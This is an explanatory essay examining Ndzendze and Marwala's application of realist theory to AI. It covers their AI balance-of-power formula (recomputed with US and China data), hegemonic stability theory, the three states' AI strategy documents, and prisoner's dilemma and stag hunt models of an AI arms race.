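# Bhaso Ndzendze on AI, the balance of power and the security dilemma

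## Ndzendze, Marwala and the realist ideas they apply to AI

Bhaso Ndzendze is a South African scholar of international relations, and Tshilidzi Marwala is a South African engineer who specialises in artificial intelligence. Together they have written two books about how AI affects relations between states. The later one, *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* (2023), contains their main argument about power and war. In it they ask what each of nine theories of international relations can explain about AI and where it needs revision.

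Realism is the oldest of the nine. Realists hold that states care above all about power, and most realists today trace this to anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce agreements. Ndzendze and Marwala apply two realist ideas to AI. The first is the balance of power, meaning the distribution of capabilities among rival states and their efforts to stop any one of them from dominating. The second is the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind.

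### The authors and their work

Ndzendze grew up in Matheko, a village near Mthatha in the Eastern Cape, and earned his doctorate in international relations at the University of the Witwatersrand. In 2021, at 25, he became the University of Johannesburg's youngest ever head of department, as Wits Vuvuzela reported in *University of Johannesburg appoints its youngest ever head of department* (2021). He is now a professor of politics and international relations there and the university's Senior Director for Global Engagement.

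Ndzendze's research centres on how territorial disputes affect Africa's trade rather than on AI, according to his profile in the University of Johannesburg's *Staff Members*. He also studies how states use technology to assert sovereignty and project power, and how state power gives rise to new technologies. As a fellow of the Berlin think tank APRI, he works on the geopolitics of digital policy, according to APRI's page *Bhaso Ndzendze*.

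Marwala, the engineer of the two, holds a master's degree in mechanical engineering from Pretoria and a doctorate from Cambridge, and has applied AI to problems in engineering, economics, politics, finance and medicine, according to United Nations University's *Professor Tshilidzi Marwala*. He wrote his doctorate on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. From 2018 to February 2023 he headed the University of Johannesburg as vice-chancellor, while Ndzendze was building his career there. On 1 March 2023 he began a five-year term as Rector of the United Nations University in Tokyo, with the rank of Under-Secretary-General of the United Nations (United Nations University, 2023). At the start of the realism chapter, he and Ndzendze cite his book *Rational Machines and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) for the claim that AI-powered machines can make decisions more efficiently than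 people, and then ask how this affects the way leaders act for their states.

Ndzendze began writing about AI and conflict in August 2018, when he was in his early twenties. His article *In an era of Artificial Intelligence, optimists for peace are warranted*, published in the Durban daily the Mercury, gave reasons to think that AI might reduce war. Two years later he wrote for Business Maverick about the clash between Huawei and Google, which he saw as an opportunity for African search engines. World Scientific published his first book with Marwala, *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies in International Relations*, in 2021, and Palgrave Macmillan published their second in 2023. The second book's chapter on liberalism refers back to two models from the first, one of deepfakes and democratic control over war, the other of automation and trade.

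In April 2026 the South African government withdrew a draft national AI policy whose reference list contained invented publications. Ndzendze (2026), in *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation*, complained that the draft gave the department of higher education no role and overlooked the implications of AI for student exchanges and the recognition of foreign degrees. He did not discuss rivalry between states in that article, so the 2023 book remains the source for his argument about power.

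The realism chapter is slightly dated. It cites nothing later than 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so its examples come from a time when far fewer people used AI and the systems could do far less. The theory is less affected, because realists study how one state stands relative to another, and that question still applies when AI's abilities change.

### Five assumptions

Realists count Thucydides as their founder. He explained the war between Athens and Sparta by the ambitions of a rising power and the insecurity they caused in the established one. Scholars now class Thucydides, Machiavelli and Hobbes as classical realists, who trace conflict to parts of human nature such as pride, fear and the wish to rule. In the twentieth century, structural realists argued instead that anarchy makes states compete for power, whether they are democracies or dictatorships and whatever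 their leaders are like.

In structural realism, power is relative. A state that doubles its army while its rival triples its own becomes weaker compared with that rival. Most structural realists also treat power as something an analyst can count, and Ndzendze and Marwala list the usual items: armoured divisions, fighter jets, nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. They then set out five assumptions that structural realists use to explain why states compete for power. These assumptions come from a 2013 textbook chapter by the American political scientist John Mearsheimer.

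1. Powerful states are the main actors in world politics, and they act under anarchy.
2. States have military capabilities with which they can harm one another, and some have more than others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions. It wants to know whether a rival accepts the existing order or means to overturn it. Speeches and policy documents may mislead, and even honest ones cannot settle what the rival will want in ten years.
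4. Each state's aim is to survive, which means keeping both its territory and its political independence.
5. States choose rationally, though they can miscalculate, because they do not know enough about each other.

The derivation is interesting because none of the five assumptions requires any state to be aggressive.

### How two peaceful states end up in an arms race

Suppose two neighbouring countries, A and B, own 100 tanks each, and neither wants the other's land. A's government decides its border is poorly defended and buys 50 more, so B's leaders now see 150 tanks across the border.

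Under anarchy, B's leaders cannot be certain that anyone will help them. A's tanks give it the capability to do harm, since tanks that can defend a border can also cross it. A's government says the purchase is defensive, but a government planning an invasion would say the same, and A may have a different government in five years. So B's leaders, who want their state to survive, have to weigh the risk of wasting money on tanks if A is peaceful against the risk of losing the country if they buy none and A attacks.

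Suppose B loses 10 units by arming and would lose 1,000 if it were conquered, and that arming would be enough to deter an attack. If *p* is the probability that A will attack if B does not arm, a rational B arms whenever *p* × 1,000 is greater than 10, or *p* is above 1 per cent. B's leaders can therefore be 98 per cent sure that A would not attack and still have good reason to arm. They order 60 tanks. A, which has 150, now faces 160, and its leaders make the same calculation.

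After a few rounds both states have spent heavily and neither is safer than it was at 100 tanks each. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. (Ndzendze and Marwala spell his name "Hertz".) Removing one of the assumptions weakens the spiral. If an outside authority could guarantee the border, B would not need the tanks. If B could read A's present and future intentions, A could prove that it was harmless. And if A had bought fortifications instead of tanks, it would have protected itself without gaining any means of invading B.

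That last case bears directly on AI. Ndzendze and Marwala end their realism chapter by observing that the words "defensive" and "offensive" will need new definitions once AI has changed how states fight, but they do not offer any. This gap matters because much of the example depended on whether B could tell defensive purchases from offensive ones.

They also use the term somewhat loosely. They describe the security dilemma as perpetual security competition, which is the result, and leave out the mechanism. States can compete endlessly because they fear each other, as A and B do, or because one of them wants to be the most powerful. The two kinds of race may look identical from the outside, but inspections and reassurance can slow a race driven by fear and will do little about one driven by ambition. An AI race is therefore not by itself evidence of a security dilemma. One would also have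 to show that the states are reacting to each other's efforts to make themselves secure.

### The branches of realism

Structural realists agree on most of this and then part company over how much power a state should want.

Defensive realists, most prominently Kenneth Waltz, think that a state should seek enough power to be secure and then stop. If state A keeps buying tanks until it has 500, its neighbours will become afraid and push back, and A's attempt to become safer will have made it less safe. On this view, the structure of the international system makes seeking too much power counterproductive, which also limits the competition between states.

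Offensive realists, most prominently Mearsheimer, draw the opposite lesson. They argue that because A can never know how much power is enough, it should take every good opportunity to gain more and, if circumstances allow, aim for hegemony, or dominance over all rivals. They see overwhelming strength as the surest protection and do not recommend conquest for its own sake.

Both camps hold that states seek survival, but they disagree on the factual question of how reliably other states push back against one that is pulling ahead. Waltz's advice is sound if they do so quickly and in concert, but if they are slow, divided or hoping that somebody else will act, a state that stops early misses a chance to gain more power. The five assumptions come from Mearsheimer, and Ndzendze and Marwala follow his offensive reading of them when they write that the system pushes every great power to look for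 chances to tip the balance overwhelmingly in its own favour. A defensive realist would accept much of the list without accepting that conclusion.

Neoclassical realists add domestic politics and a state's ability to mobilise its society's resources, both of which structural realists leave out. Norrin Ripsman, Jeffrey Taliaferro and Steven Lobell, three of the school's main writers, argue that governments rarely get clear information from the international system about what they face. In the 1930s, for example, the British argued for years about whether Germany was a threat at all. Neoclassical realists also distinguish national power from state power. National power is the population's wealth, technology and skill, and state power is the part of it that a government can actually use. Ndzendze and Marwala illustrate the difference with Aaron Friedberg's history of the United States during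 the Cold War, when the country never turned its resources into state power as fully as it might have. In the example above, A could have all the steel and engineers it needs and still build no tanks, because its parliament won't approve the taxes or its firms prefer to make cars.

Structural realists have a related notion of latent power, which is the wealth, people and skills that a state can turn into military power. Ndzendze and Marwala adapt it by counting money for AI research instead of general wealth, and AI developers instead of population. They then build a formula for comparing two states, which they call the AI balance of power. They present this as a turn to neoclassical realism, while acknowledging that many realists reject that school. The choice suits AI because governments do not own most of the AI expertise in their countries, so the power they gain from it depends largely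 on how well they can draw on it.

### One theory among nine

Ndzendze and Marwala apply realist ideas to AI, but they are not realists, or at least not without qualification. In their introduction, they ask whether AI calls for a new theory of international relations or whether the existing ones are enough. They leave the final answer to the future, but they think the existing theories remain useful once modified. They say explicitly that they do not mean to test the theories against one another or to advocate any of them. They describe each theory, the circumstances in which it arose and its main texts, and then apply it to AI.

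The other eight theories vary widely. Liberals expect trade, institutions and democracy to restrain war. Dependency theorists study how poor economies remain subordinate to rich ones. Hegemonic stability theorists hold that one dominant state keeps order. The English School treats states as members of a society with shared rules. A single chapter covers constructivism, postcolonial theory, feminism and green theory, which is concerned with ecology. Ndzendze's University of Johannesburg profile lists a similar mix of theories he works with, including neoclassical realism, dependency theory and the thesis that democracies do not fight each other.

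Ndzendze and Marwala criticise realism for saying little about private corporations, which produce much of the world's AI. Realism also describes rival states guarding their own capabilities, but researchers in several countries often build AI systems together, and governments and others are trying to agree on common ethical rules. Realists consider only major powers and focus mainly on military strength, whereas AI affects trade, diplomacy and development everywhere. Ndzendze and Marwala conclude that anyone who relied on realism alone would struggle to understand a world that AI dominates. Their criticism about corporations applies most to structural realism, because neoclassical realists already take account of firms and other domestic actors, as Ndzendze and Marwala point out earlier in the same chapter.

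The United States and India have put up barriers to Chinese apps and devices. Ndzendze and Marwala regard this as a paradox for liberals, since democracies that shut out foreign technology in peacetime become a little less liberal themselves. They use the English School to interpret the barriers as a sign of who counts as a member of international society. A realist would see no paradox, because a state is protecting its position against a rival. All of these readings are plausible, but Ndzendze and Marwala have ruled out comparing theories, so they cannot decide which best explains the barriers.

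## Measuring the AI balance of power, and what a closing gap predicts

Ndzendze and Marwala treat AI as latent power because most of it is first developed in the civilian sector, and a government can quickly turn a country's AI laboratories and programmers to military work once a war starts. A firm that trains cameras to spot faulty parts on an assembly line already has many of the skills needed to train them to spot tanks. A count of missiles and soldiers therefore leaves out part of a state's strength. Ndzendze and Marwala intend their AI balance of power to supplement figures for military budgets, nuclear stockpiles and troop numbers.

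### The formula

Formula 4.1, in the realism chapter, compares a state with a rival on three markers:

- the country's average score on an innovation index, such as the World Economic Forum's
- the number of AI patents with industrial and military uses that belong only to that country and that it has deployed in the past ten years
- technology's share of the country's exports, with an allowance for the change since the previous year (they do not explain how to make it)

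They add the three together and subtract R, the rival's total on the same markers:

AI balance of power = innovation score + AI patents + technology's share of exports − R

In their example, a state has 7 for innovation, 20 for patents and 50 for exports, and its rival's total is 60. They calculate (7 + 20 + 50) − 60 = 17 and conclude that the state leads by 17. But just before the example, they say that a positive score means the state is behind and a negative score means it is ahead, which would put this state behind by 17. The example is right and the rule is reversed, since a state's own markers are added to its score and more patents should not make it look weaker.

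The mismatched units are harder to fix. The total of 77 adds 7 points on an index, 20 patents and 50 per cent of exports, which have no common unit. One extra patent raises the total as much as one extra percentage point of exports, so a country whose technology exports fell from 50 to 40 per cent of all its exports could restore its score with ten more patents.

The formula also omits research funding and the number of AI engineers relative to population, which Ndzendze and Marwala had proposed measuring a few lines earlier. They leave these out because they think the measure should focus on outputs. But latent power is a state's potential, and funding and engineers are closer to potential than finished patents are, although the choice is defensible because governments can waste research money. The formula also has no term for a government's ability to mobilise what its society owns, which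 was the reason for turning to neoclassical realism, so a patent held by a company that refuses military work counts the same as one held by an army laboratory.

### The United States and China

Ndzendze and Marwala never put real countries into the formula. Doing so for the United States and China takes several substitutions.

The *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, can replace the World Economic Forum's scores as a measure of innovation. It gives the United States 61.7 and China 56.6. The two countries ranked third and tenth in that edition and again in 2026, as Yicai Global reported in *China Retains 10th Spot in WIPO Ranking of World's Most Innovative Economies* (2026).

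The latest comparable patent figures cover only 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, counts 97,990 AI patents granted to China that year and 15,920 to the United States. (The report's text gives 15,290 for the United States, but the higher figure in its chart fits the percentages better.) The counts include patents for any use, and many may never have been put into practice.

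For exports, the substitute is high-technology goods as a share of manufactured exports in 2023, which does not account for yearly change. The data aggregator Knoema lists high-technology exports of $208.5 billion for the United States and $825.0 billion for China on its pages *United States of America* and *China*. Total manufactured exports were $1.22 trillion and $3.11 trillion, according to Voronoi's *Global Leaders in Manufactured Goods Exports* (2025). The high-technology share was therefore about 17.1 per cent for the United States and 26.5 per cent for China. These shares are rough because the figures come from different compilers, and "high technology" here includes aircraft and medicines as well as computers.

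The right-hand half of the table rescales each marker so that the leading country has 100 and the other has its proportion of that.

| Marker | US | China | US minus China | US, rescaled | China, rescaled | US minus China, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation score | 61.7 | 56.6 | +5.1 | 100 | 91.7 | +8.3 |
| AI patents | 15,920 | 97,990 | −82,070 | 16.2 | 100 | −83.8 |
| Technology's share of exports (%) | 17.1 | 26.5 | −9.4 | 64.5 | 100 | −35.5 |
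| Total | 15,998.8 | 98,073.1 | −82,074.3 | 180.7 | 291.7 | −111.0 |

On the raw figures, the United States trails by 82,074 points, and patents account for all but about four of them. The raw formula is in effect a patent count, because innovation scores and technology's share of exports can together change the gap by at most 200 points.

The American deficit also depends heavily on who counts the patents. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model on patents that people had labelled by hand. They report that 97 per cent of the patents it flags as AI are AI patents, and that it finds 91 per cent of all AI patents. They put the US patent office's own classifier at 40.5 and 37.5 per cent on the same measures. Their method gives 2023 totals of 183,302 for China and 48,197 for the United States, according to *China Leads the World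 in AI Patents*, a summary from Stanford's centre on China's economy (SCCEI). Putting those totals into the raw formula raises the American deficit from 82,074 to 135,109.

After rescaling, the result depends much less on which patent count is used. The American deficit is 111 points with the first count and 101 with the second. Patents still matter more than the other two markers combined, but they no longer make them negligible. However, the rescaled version weights the three markers equally, and neither realism nor the book gives a reason for that or any other weighting.

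### Are the patents worth the same?

In her *Review* (2023) of the book, Amelia Arsenault, a doctoral student at Cornell University, accepted the intuition that a state's access to AI depends on its domestic industry, but she objected to counting patents. Patents differ greatly in purpose and capability, so "not all AI patents or innovations are equal". She added that algorithms, unlike conventional arms, are immaterial and largely invisible. A satellite that can photograph a tank division cannot photograph a program or count its copies. Patent counts may also miss a military's best software, because patents are published and the military has good reason to keep that software secret.

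Her first point can change which country comes out ahead. A common but imperfect measure of a patent's influence is how often later patents cite it. By Stanford HAI's count, American patents received 51.9 per cent of the citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8 per cent. If citations replace the number of patents in the rescaled formula, the United States goes from 111 points behind China to about 15 points ahead.

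That does not settle who is ahead, because citations are also a flawed measure. Inventors tend to cite patents from their own country, and Stanford HAI notes that researchers have questioned the link between citations and technological impact. Studies also disagree about which country draws more on the other's work. Stanford HAI finds that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues find that Chinese AI inventors rely more on American work than American inventors do on Chinese work. They also find that investors in both countries value a listed company's AI patents more highly than its other patents, which is a reason not to dismiss China's patents as padding.

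### Invention, adoption and computing power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology such as electricity or the computer makes a country powerful when firms throughout the economy adopt it. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to focus on who invents and sells a technology, which is what patents and exports measure. In his account, adoption takes decades and depends on a large supply of ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to local uses. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial economy. Ding attributes this to American firms spreading new machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. Japan overtook American firms in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s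 but never overtook the American economy, which made wider use of computers.

If Ding is right, the number of AI engineers relative to population, the marker that Ndzendze and Marwala proposed and then dropped, is one of the most useful they could have chosen. Their condition that a country must have deployed its patents is a small step towards measuring adoption, but an invention that one factory uses still counts as much as one that ten thousand use.

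The main doubt about applying Ding's argument to AI is that his cases unfolded over decades. A laboratory with an unusually capable model might give its government an advantage in cyberattack or intelligence within months, long before the average firm had changed how it works. If power comes that way, computing capacity and the quality of the best models are better measures.

The United States leads on those measures, by amounts that vary widely. It has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI, though this count ignores their size. The chapter *Research and Development* lists 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. An online version of the chapter lists 59 and 35, almost the same ratio. The two countries are much closer in model quality, with the best American model leading the best Chinese one by only 2.7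 per cent in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

### From a shrinking lead to war

In chapter 6, Ndzendze and Marwala try to connect the distribution of AI capabilities to the risk of war. They use hegemonic stability theory, which predicts that war becomes more likely as the dominant state's lead shrinks.

The dominant state, or hegemon, needs both wealth and military strength. It sets rules that weaker states have little choice but to follow, and it can stop others from using force to close off trade. As rivals catch up, they have less reason to accept rules they did not write, and the hegemon has more reason to fear them. The political scientist George Modelski described this as a cycle of about a century. In his account, a global war opened each new period, and Portugal dominated from 1494, followed by the Netherlands, then Britain twice, and the United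 States from 1945.

Ndzendze and Marwala derive a testable claim from the theory, that no war between states should break out in a region, or in the world, while its largest economy maintains or increases its relative size. As a claim about the whole world, this is too strong. The American share of world output rose in the late 1990s, yet in 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia, and India and Pakistan fought at Kargil. Limiting the claim to wars between great powers would leave few cases to test it on, because such wars are so rare.

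The chapter contains two AI versions of the theory. At the start of the chapter, peace depends on the relative *economic size* of the state with the most advanced military AI. Later in the chapter, it depends on that state's lead in *military spending on AI*, and conflict becomes more likely when the lead "declines considerably". The two versions can lead to different predictions, because a country's economy can keep growing while a rival catches up with its spending on military AI.

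Ndzendze and Marwala illustrate the spending version of their hypothesis with a graph of a leading power and a rising one, with wars at time points 4, 7 and 10. The caption calls this a correlation, but they acknowledge that the data are hypothetical, so the graph cannot support the hypothesis. They do not say how large a decline is "considerable" or how soon a war should follow, so the hypothesis would be hard to disprove. It also fits poorly with Marwala's own earlier modelling, which linked military parity to a lower risk of war when both sides know about it.

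### The evidence from 2017 to 2019

Ndzendze and Marwala's real evidence is a sequence of events between the United States and China. In 2017 Google's AlphaGo program beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Go. That year Chinese start-ups received 48 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI, more than American start-ups received, a figure they take from the investor Kai-Fu Lee. A trade war followed, and in May 2019 the American government restricted technology trade on national security grounds, and Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, lost access to Google's Android system. Ndzendze and Marwala suggest that the United States may have been trying to stop a rival AI superpower from emerging.

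That reading is plausible, but they wrongly describe President Trump's order of 15 May 2019 as a ban on exporting American information technology. The order allowed his government to block American purchases of foreign communications equipment that it considered a security risk. The limits on sales to Huawei came from the Commerce Department, which announced the same day that it was adding the company to its trade blacklist. The difference matters because keeping a rival's equipment out of one's own networks is defensive, while cutting the rival off from its suppliers weakens it.

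The larger problem is that the hypothesis is about military spending and war, while the evidence is about venture capital for start-ups, tariffs and export bans. At best, the episode shows that a leading state may restrict trade when a rival catches up.

Later events do not follow the pattern either. Cheng Yu reported in China Daily (*Report affirms China's AI rise*, 2026) that the United States had a 23-fold advantage in AI investment by 2025. If tension depended on the funding gap, it should have eased as the American lead grew. Instead, the United States barred sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A defender of the theory could reply that Washington was reacting to China's technological progress rather than its funding, or that American restrictions helped widen the gap. Both replies are reasonable, but accepting either means no longer using spending as the measure.

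### Total military spending as a stand-in

Governments rarely publish what they spend on military AI, so Ndzendze and Marwala propose using total military spending instead. They argue that fully autonomous AI is unlikely in the foreseeable future, so the state with the largest economy should also have the most advanced military AI. They compare this with nuclear weapons, whose growth has tracked total military spending in most nuclear states.

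North Korea is an obvious exception, with nuclear weapons and a small economy. The figures in the chapter's own conclusion are more damaging to the proxy. The US Defense Department planned to spend $4 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.5 per cent of its budget, while six American technology companies had recently spent a combined $54 billion on research and development. With 99.5 per cent of the money going on other things, the defence budget will mostly track salaries, ships and fuel. The gap between public and private spending has since grown. American public contracts and grants for AI came to about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI, while private investment reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

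The assumption about autonomy also looks weaker now. Ndzendze and Marwala cited experts who thought that AI able to take full charge of functions in government, diplomacy or war was decades or even centuries away. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and drones in Ukraine have steered themselves to their targets after losing contact with their operators. These abilities are still far from running a war, but the more work software can do, the less an army's strength depends on how many people it pays, and the less reliable total spending becomes as a guide to AI power.

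The theory's prediction for the United States and China today depends on how power is measured. The United States still spends about three times as much on its military as China, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for 2024. Its lead in private AI investment is far larger, although that figure excludes state funding, which matters more in China. By either measure, the United States looks secure as the hegemon and the risk of war should be low. If power is measured by the quality of the best AI models, the risk should be high, because the leading Chinese systems are only some months behind. China overtook the United States in number of patents around 2020, so by that measure the dangerous moment has already passed.

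## The security dilemma in US, Chinese and Russian AI strategies

Hegemonic stability theory concerns which state is ahead, while the security dilemma depends on what governments fear. Ndzendze and Marwala look for evidence of that fear in official documents from China, Russia and the United States. They find that each country considers itself behind its rivals or likely to fall behind, and they call this "the AI security dilemma in practice".

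### Three countries that feared being behind

China's government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in 2017. It wanted to move first in a technology that it expected to transform the economy, and it called for civilian and military researchers to share their results. In a passage that Ndzendze and Marwala quote in a footnote, the government also wrote that China lacked major original results in areas such as basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers.

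In a 2019 decree, President Putin said Russia had "considerable potential" to become a leader in AI but acknowledged that it was not yet among the leading countries. He presented his strategy as necessary for Russia's technological independence.

The American document is the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission. The commissioners wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and accused Russia and China of using cyberattacks and disinformation to steal American data and interfere in American democracy.

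The Chinese and Russian documents are government policy, whereas the American one is advice from a commission that wanted the government to act. President Trump's executive order on AI of February 2019 described the United States as the world leader in AI research and deployment. If Ndzendze and Marwala had used that order instead, the United States would have looked like a country protecting a lead.

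They add, however, that the three governments worry about their sovereignty but not, at least openly, about their survival, so the governments may see AI as a "mid-range threat", serious enough to compete over but unable to destroy them. All three have nuclear weapons, which makes invasion a remote danger, and their main disagreements concern the regimes in power rather than each other's territory.

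The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because the realist definition of survival already includes political independence. But the size of the threat still matters. In the tank example, any chance of attack above 1 per cent justified arming. If defeat had been a tenth as bad for B, arming would have been justified only above 10 per cent. A state that sees AI as a mid-range threat can therefore accept more risk for the sake of restraint.

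### Fear, ambition and lobbying

A security dilemma arises from measures that a rival took for its own safety, so a government can believe it is behind without being in one. The American commissioners instead complained of hostile acts that they said Russia and China had already committed. If they were right, the United States had an ordinary reason to arm itself.

Realists should also hesitate to infer a government's fears from the strategy documents it chooses to publish. Ndzendze and Marwala themselves list five realist assumptions, one of which is that states cannot rely on a rival's policy documents to learn what it wants.

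Economic ambition would explain much of the Chinese plan. The government set a target of a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and a ministry that wants funding for new industries has good reason to stress how far behind they are. American policy is harder to explain this way. The ban on selling advanced AI chips to China costs American companies revenue, which suggests that Washington is concerned with more than money. But both a frightened state and one that wants to dominate would have reason to hold back a competitor.

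Ndzendze and Marwala suggest lobbying as another explanation. In his 1961 farewell address, President Eisenhower warned of a "military-industrial complex" through which arms manufacturers influence the government. Ndzendze and Marwala see signs of an "AI-military-industrial complex" when company heads and leading researchers insist that the United States is not keeping up, even though it leads on all the major measures. An offensive realist would approve of a leading state trying to widen its lead, but others, they write, might see a state held captive by its industrial and academic elite.

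The commission's membership gives some support to this suspicion. Schmidt's colleagues included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, points out that the Pentagon has since awarded multi-billion-dollar contracts to all four companies. But few people outside such companies knew the technology as well, and the commission's warning could be correct even if its members' companies profited from it.

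He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications that use the phrase "AI cold war", along with policy documents. Critics in this literature argue that the phrase exaggerates China's abilities, helps technology companies resist regulation and may bring about the military rivalry it describes. They compare it to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on Soviet advantages that turned out not to exist. Some critics accept that many people who use the phrase sincerely believe in the threat.

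The charge of exaggeration has weakened with time. The critics note that the United States produced 61 notable AI models and China only 15, but by 2025, on Stanford's count, the American total was less than twice the Chinese one. The point about political uses remains stronger, and it also applies to China. He and Heeks cite the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, who argues that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. An admission of weakness may therefore be aimed at provincial officials as much as at Washington.

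Better evidence that the two countries react to each other appeared after Ndzendze and Marwala had finished their book. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes how ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders anxious about losing ground to the United States. Even this is an imperfect example of a security dilemma, because ChatGPT was a product built by OpenAI, not a defensive measure by the American government. Chinese leaders also feared for the regime's security and ideological control at home, so part of their response was to regulate generative AI in China.

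### Two ways to model the dilemma

Ndzendze and Marwala describe the security dilemma as perpetual competition, which corresponds to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. The American political scientist Robert Jervis also modelled it as a stag hunt in his 1978 article on cooperation under the security dilemma. The two games lead to different conclusions about whether states can escape the dilemma.

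The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a hare, he gets the hare and the others go hungry. Each hunter would rather share the stag, but he will stay only if he trusts the others to stay.

In the table, two states each choose whether to arm or show restraint. Each number is the value of an outcome to the state making the choice.

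| Own choice | Prisoner's dilemma: rival restrains | Prisoner's dilemma: rival arms | Stag hunt: rival restrains | Stag hunt: rival arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Arm | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by arming whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival does not arm, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does. Both states therefore arm and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if neither had armed. Trust does not help, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still arm.

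In the stag hunt, restraint is the better choice if the rival also shows restraint. Let *p* be the probability that it will. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* exceeds two thirds. A sensible government would arm if it put the probability at 60 per cent, but not at 80 per cent.

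Jervis stressed that states can change these numbers. Suppose inspections give a state early warning of cheating, so the payoff for showing restraint alone rises from 0 to 1. The threshold in the stag hunt then falls from two thirds to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspections do not change the temptation to arm while the other side shows restraint.

Repetition can help even there. Suppose each state shows restraint until the other arms and then arms for good, and each round is followed by another with probability *q*. A state gets 3/(1 − *q*) from lasting restraint and 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*) from breaking it, so restraint is the better choice if *q* is above one half. AI makes this difficult because a state can hide a new algorithm more easily than a new missile base, so its rival may not notice the breach. A government that expects the first country with superhuman AI to gain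 a permanent advantage will also not care much about later rounds.

### What governments have said and done since 2025

Whether the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on whether each government would rather lead alone than have both hold back. American policy suggests a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state prefers leading alone (a payoff of 5) to mutual restraint (3). The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and declared it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

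American officials also still express fear. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the "superhero" comparison. A politician who sees the rivalry in these terms is unlikely to consider that China might be arming out of fear.

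Chinese leaders continue to speak of a gap. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China had to face up to its shortcomings in AI and redouble its efforts. In July his government published a plan for global AI governance and proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. In August it set targets for spreading AI through the economy, and DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) puts plans for an AI-powered economy at the centre of China's approach. The proposals for cooperation would suit a state playing a stag hunt, but also one that is behind and hopes international rules will slow the leader down.

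Russia best fits Ndzendze and Marwala's point about sovereignty. In November 2025 Putin said Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign AI systems, calling this a question of sovereignty.

What governments do is more informative than what they publish. African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, an article from the South African Institute for Security Studies, describes how the American government temporarily blocked the export of Claude Mythos in 2026. Mythos, an Anthropic model, was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The government relented because it feared giving up its narrow lead over China. Both games predict that Washington would abandon this unilateral restraint if it expected no similar restraint from Beijing.

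There are also signs of cooperation. TechCentral reported in May 2026 that the two countries would coordinate on AI threats. Around the time Trump and Xi met that month, Zhang (2026), a researcher at the Australia-China Relations Institute, wrote that neither side could risk conceding leadership, but that neither could fully isolate itself from the other without substantial costs to itself and the global economy. If she is right, the two governments will keep competing while seeking limited agreements on shared dangers.

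### Companies as players

The games above have two players, each of which can decide to stop. It is doubtful that a state can do this when private companies build the technology. Ndzendze and Marwala note that the American commissioners admitted their government could not succeed without industry and universities, and they call this an affront to structural realism. China's plan also gives companies the leading role in choosing which technologies to develop.

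This makes restraint harder to promise. Suppose that a country has five leading AI companies, each with a 90 per cent chance of obeying an agreement, and that they decide independently. The chance that all five obey is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. That is below the two thirds that the rival needs in the stag hunt, so the rival should arm, even though each company will probably comply. A government can improve the odds through licences, audits and penalties. Foreign policy is therefore part of the case for domestic regulation, which companies that use China as an argument against regulation tend to overlook.

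Ingvild Bode, in *AI Technologies and International Relations*, objects that the arms-race frame leads scholars to assume from the outset that great powers are the actors that matter, and so to neglect technology companies, the Global South and chances to cooperate. She thinks a milder word such as "competition" changes little. She points out that companies influence international rules directly, through seats on expert boards and invitations to summits. They also do so indirectly, because without binding rules, the people who design and use AI set the standards in practice.

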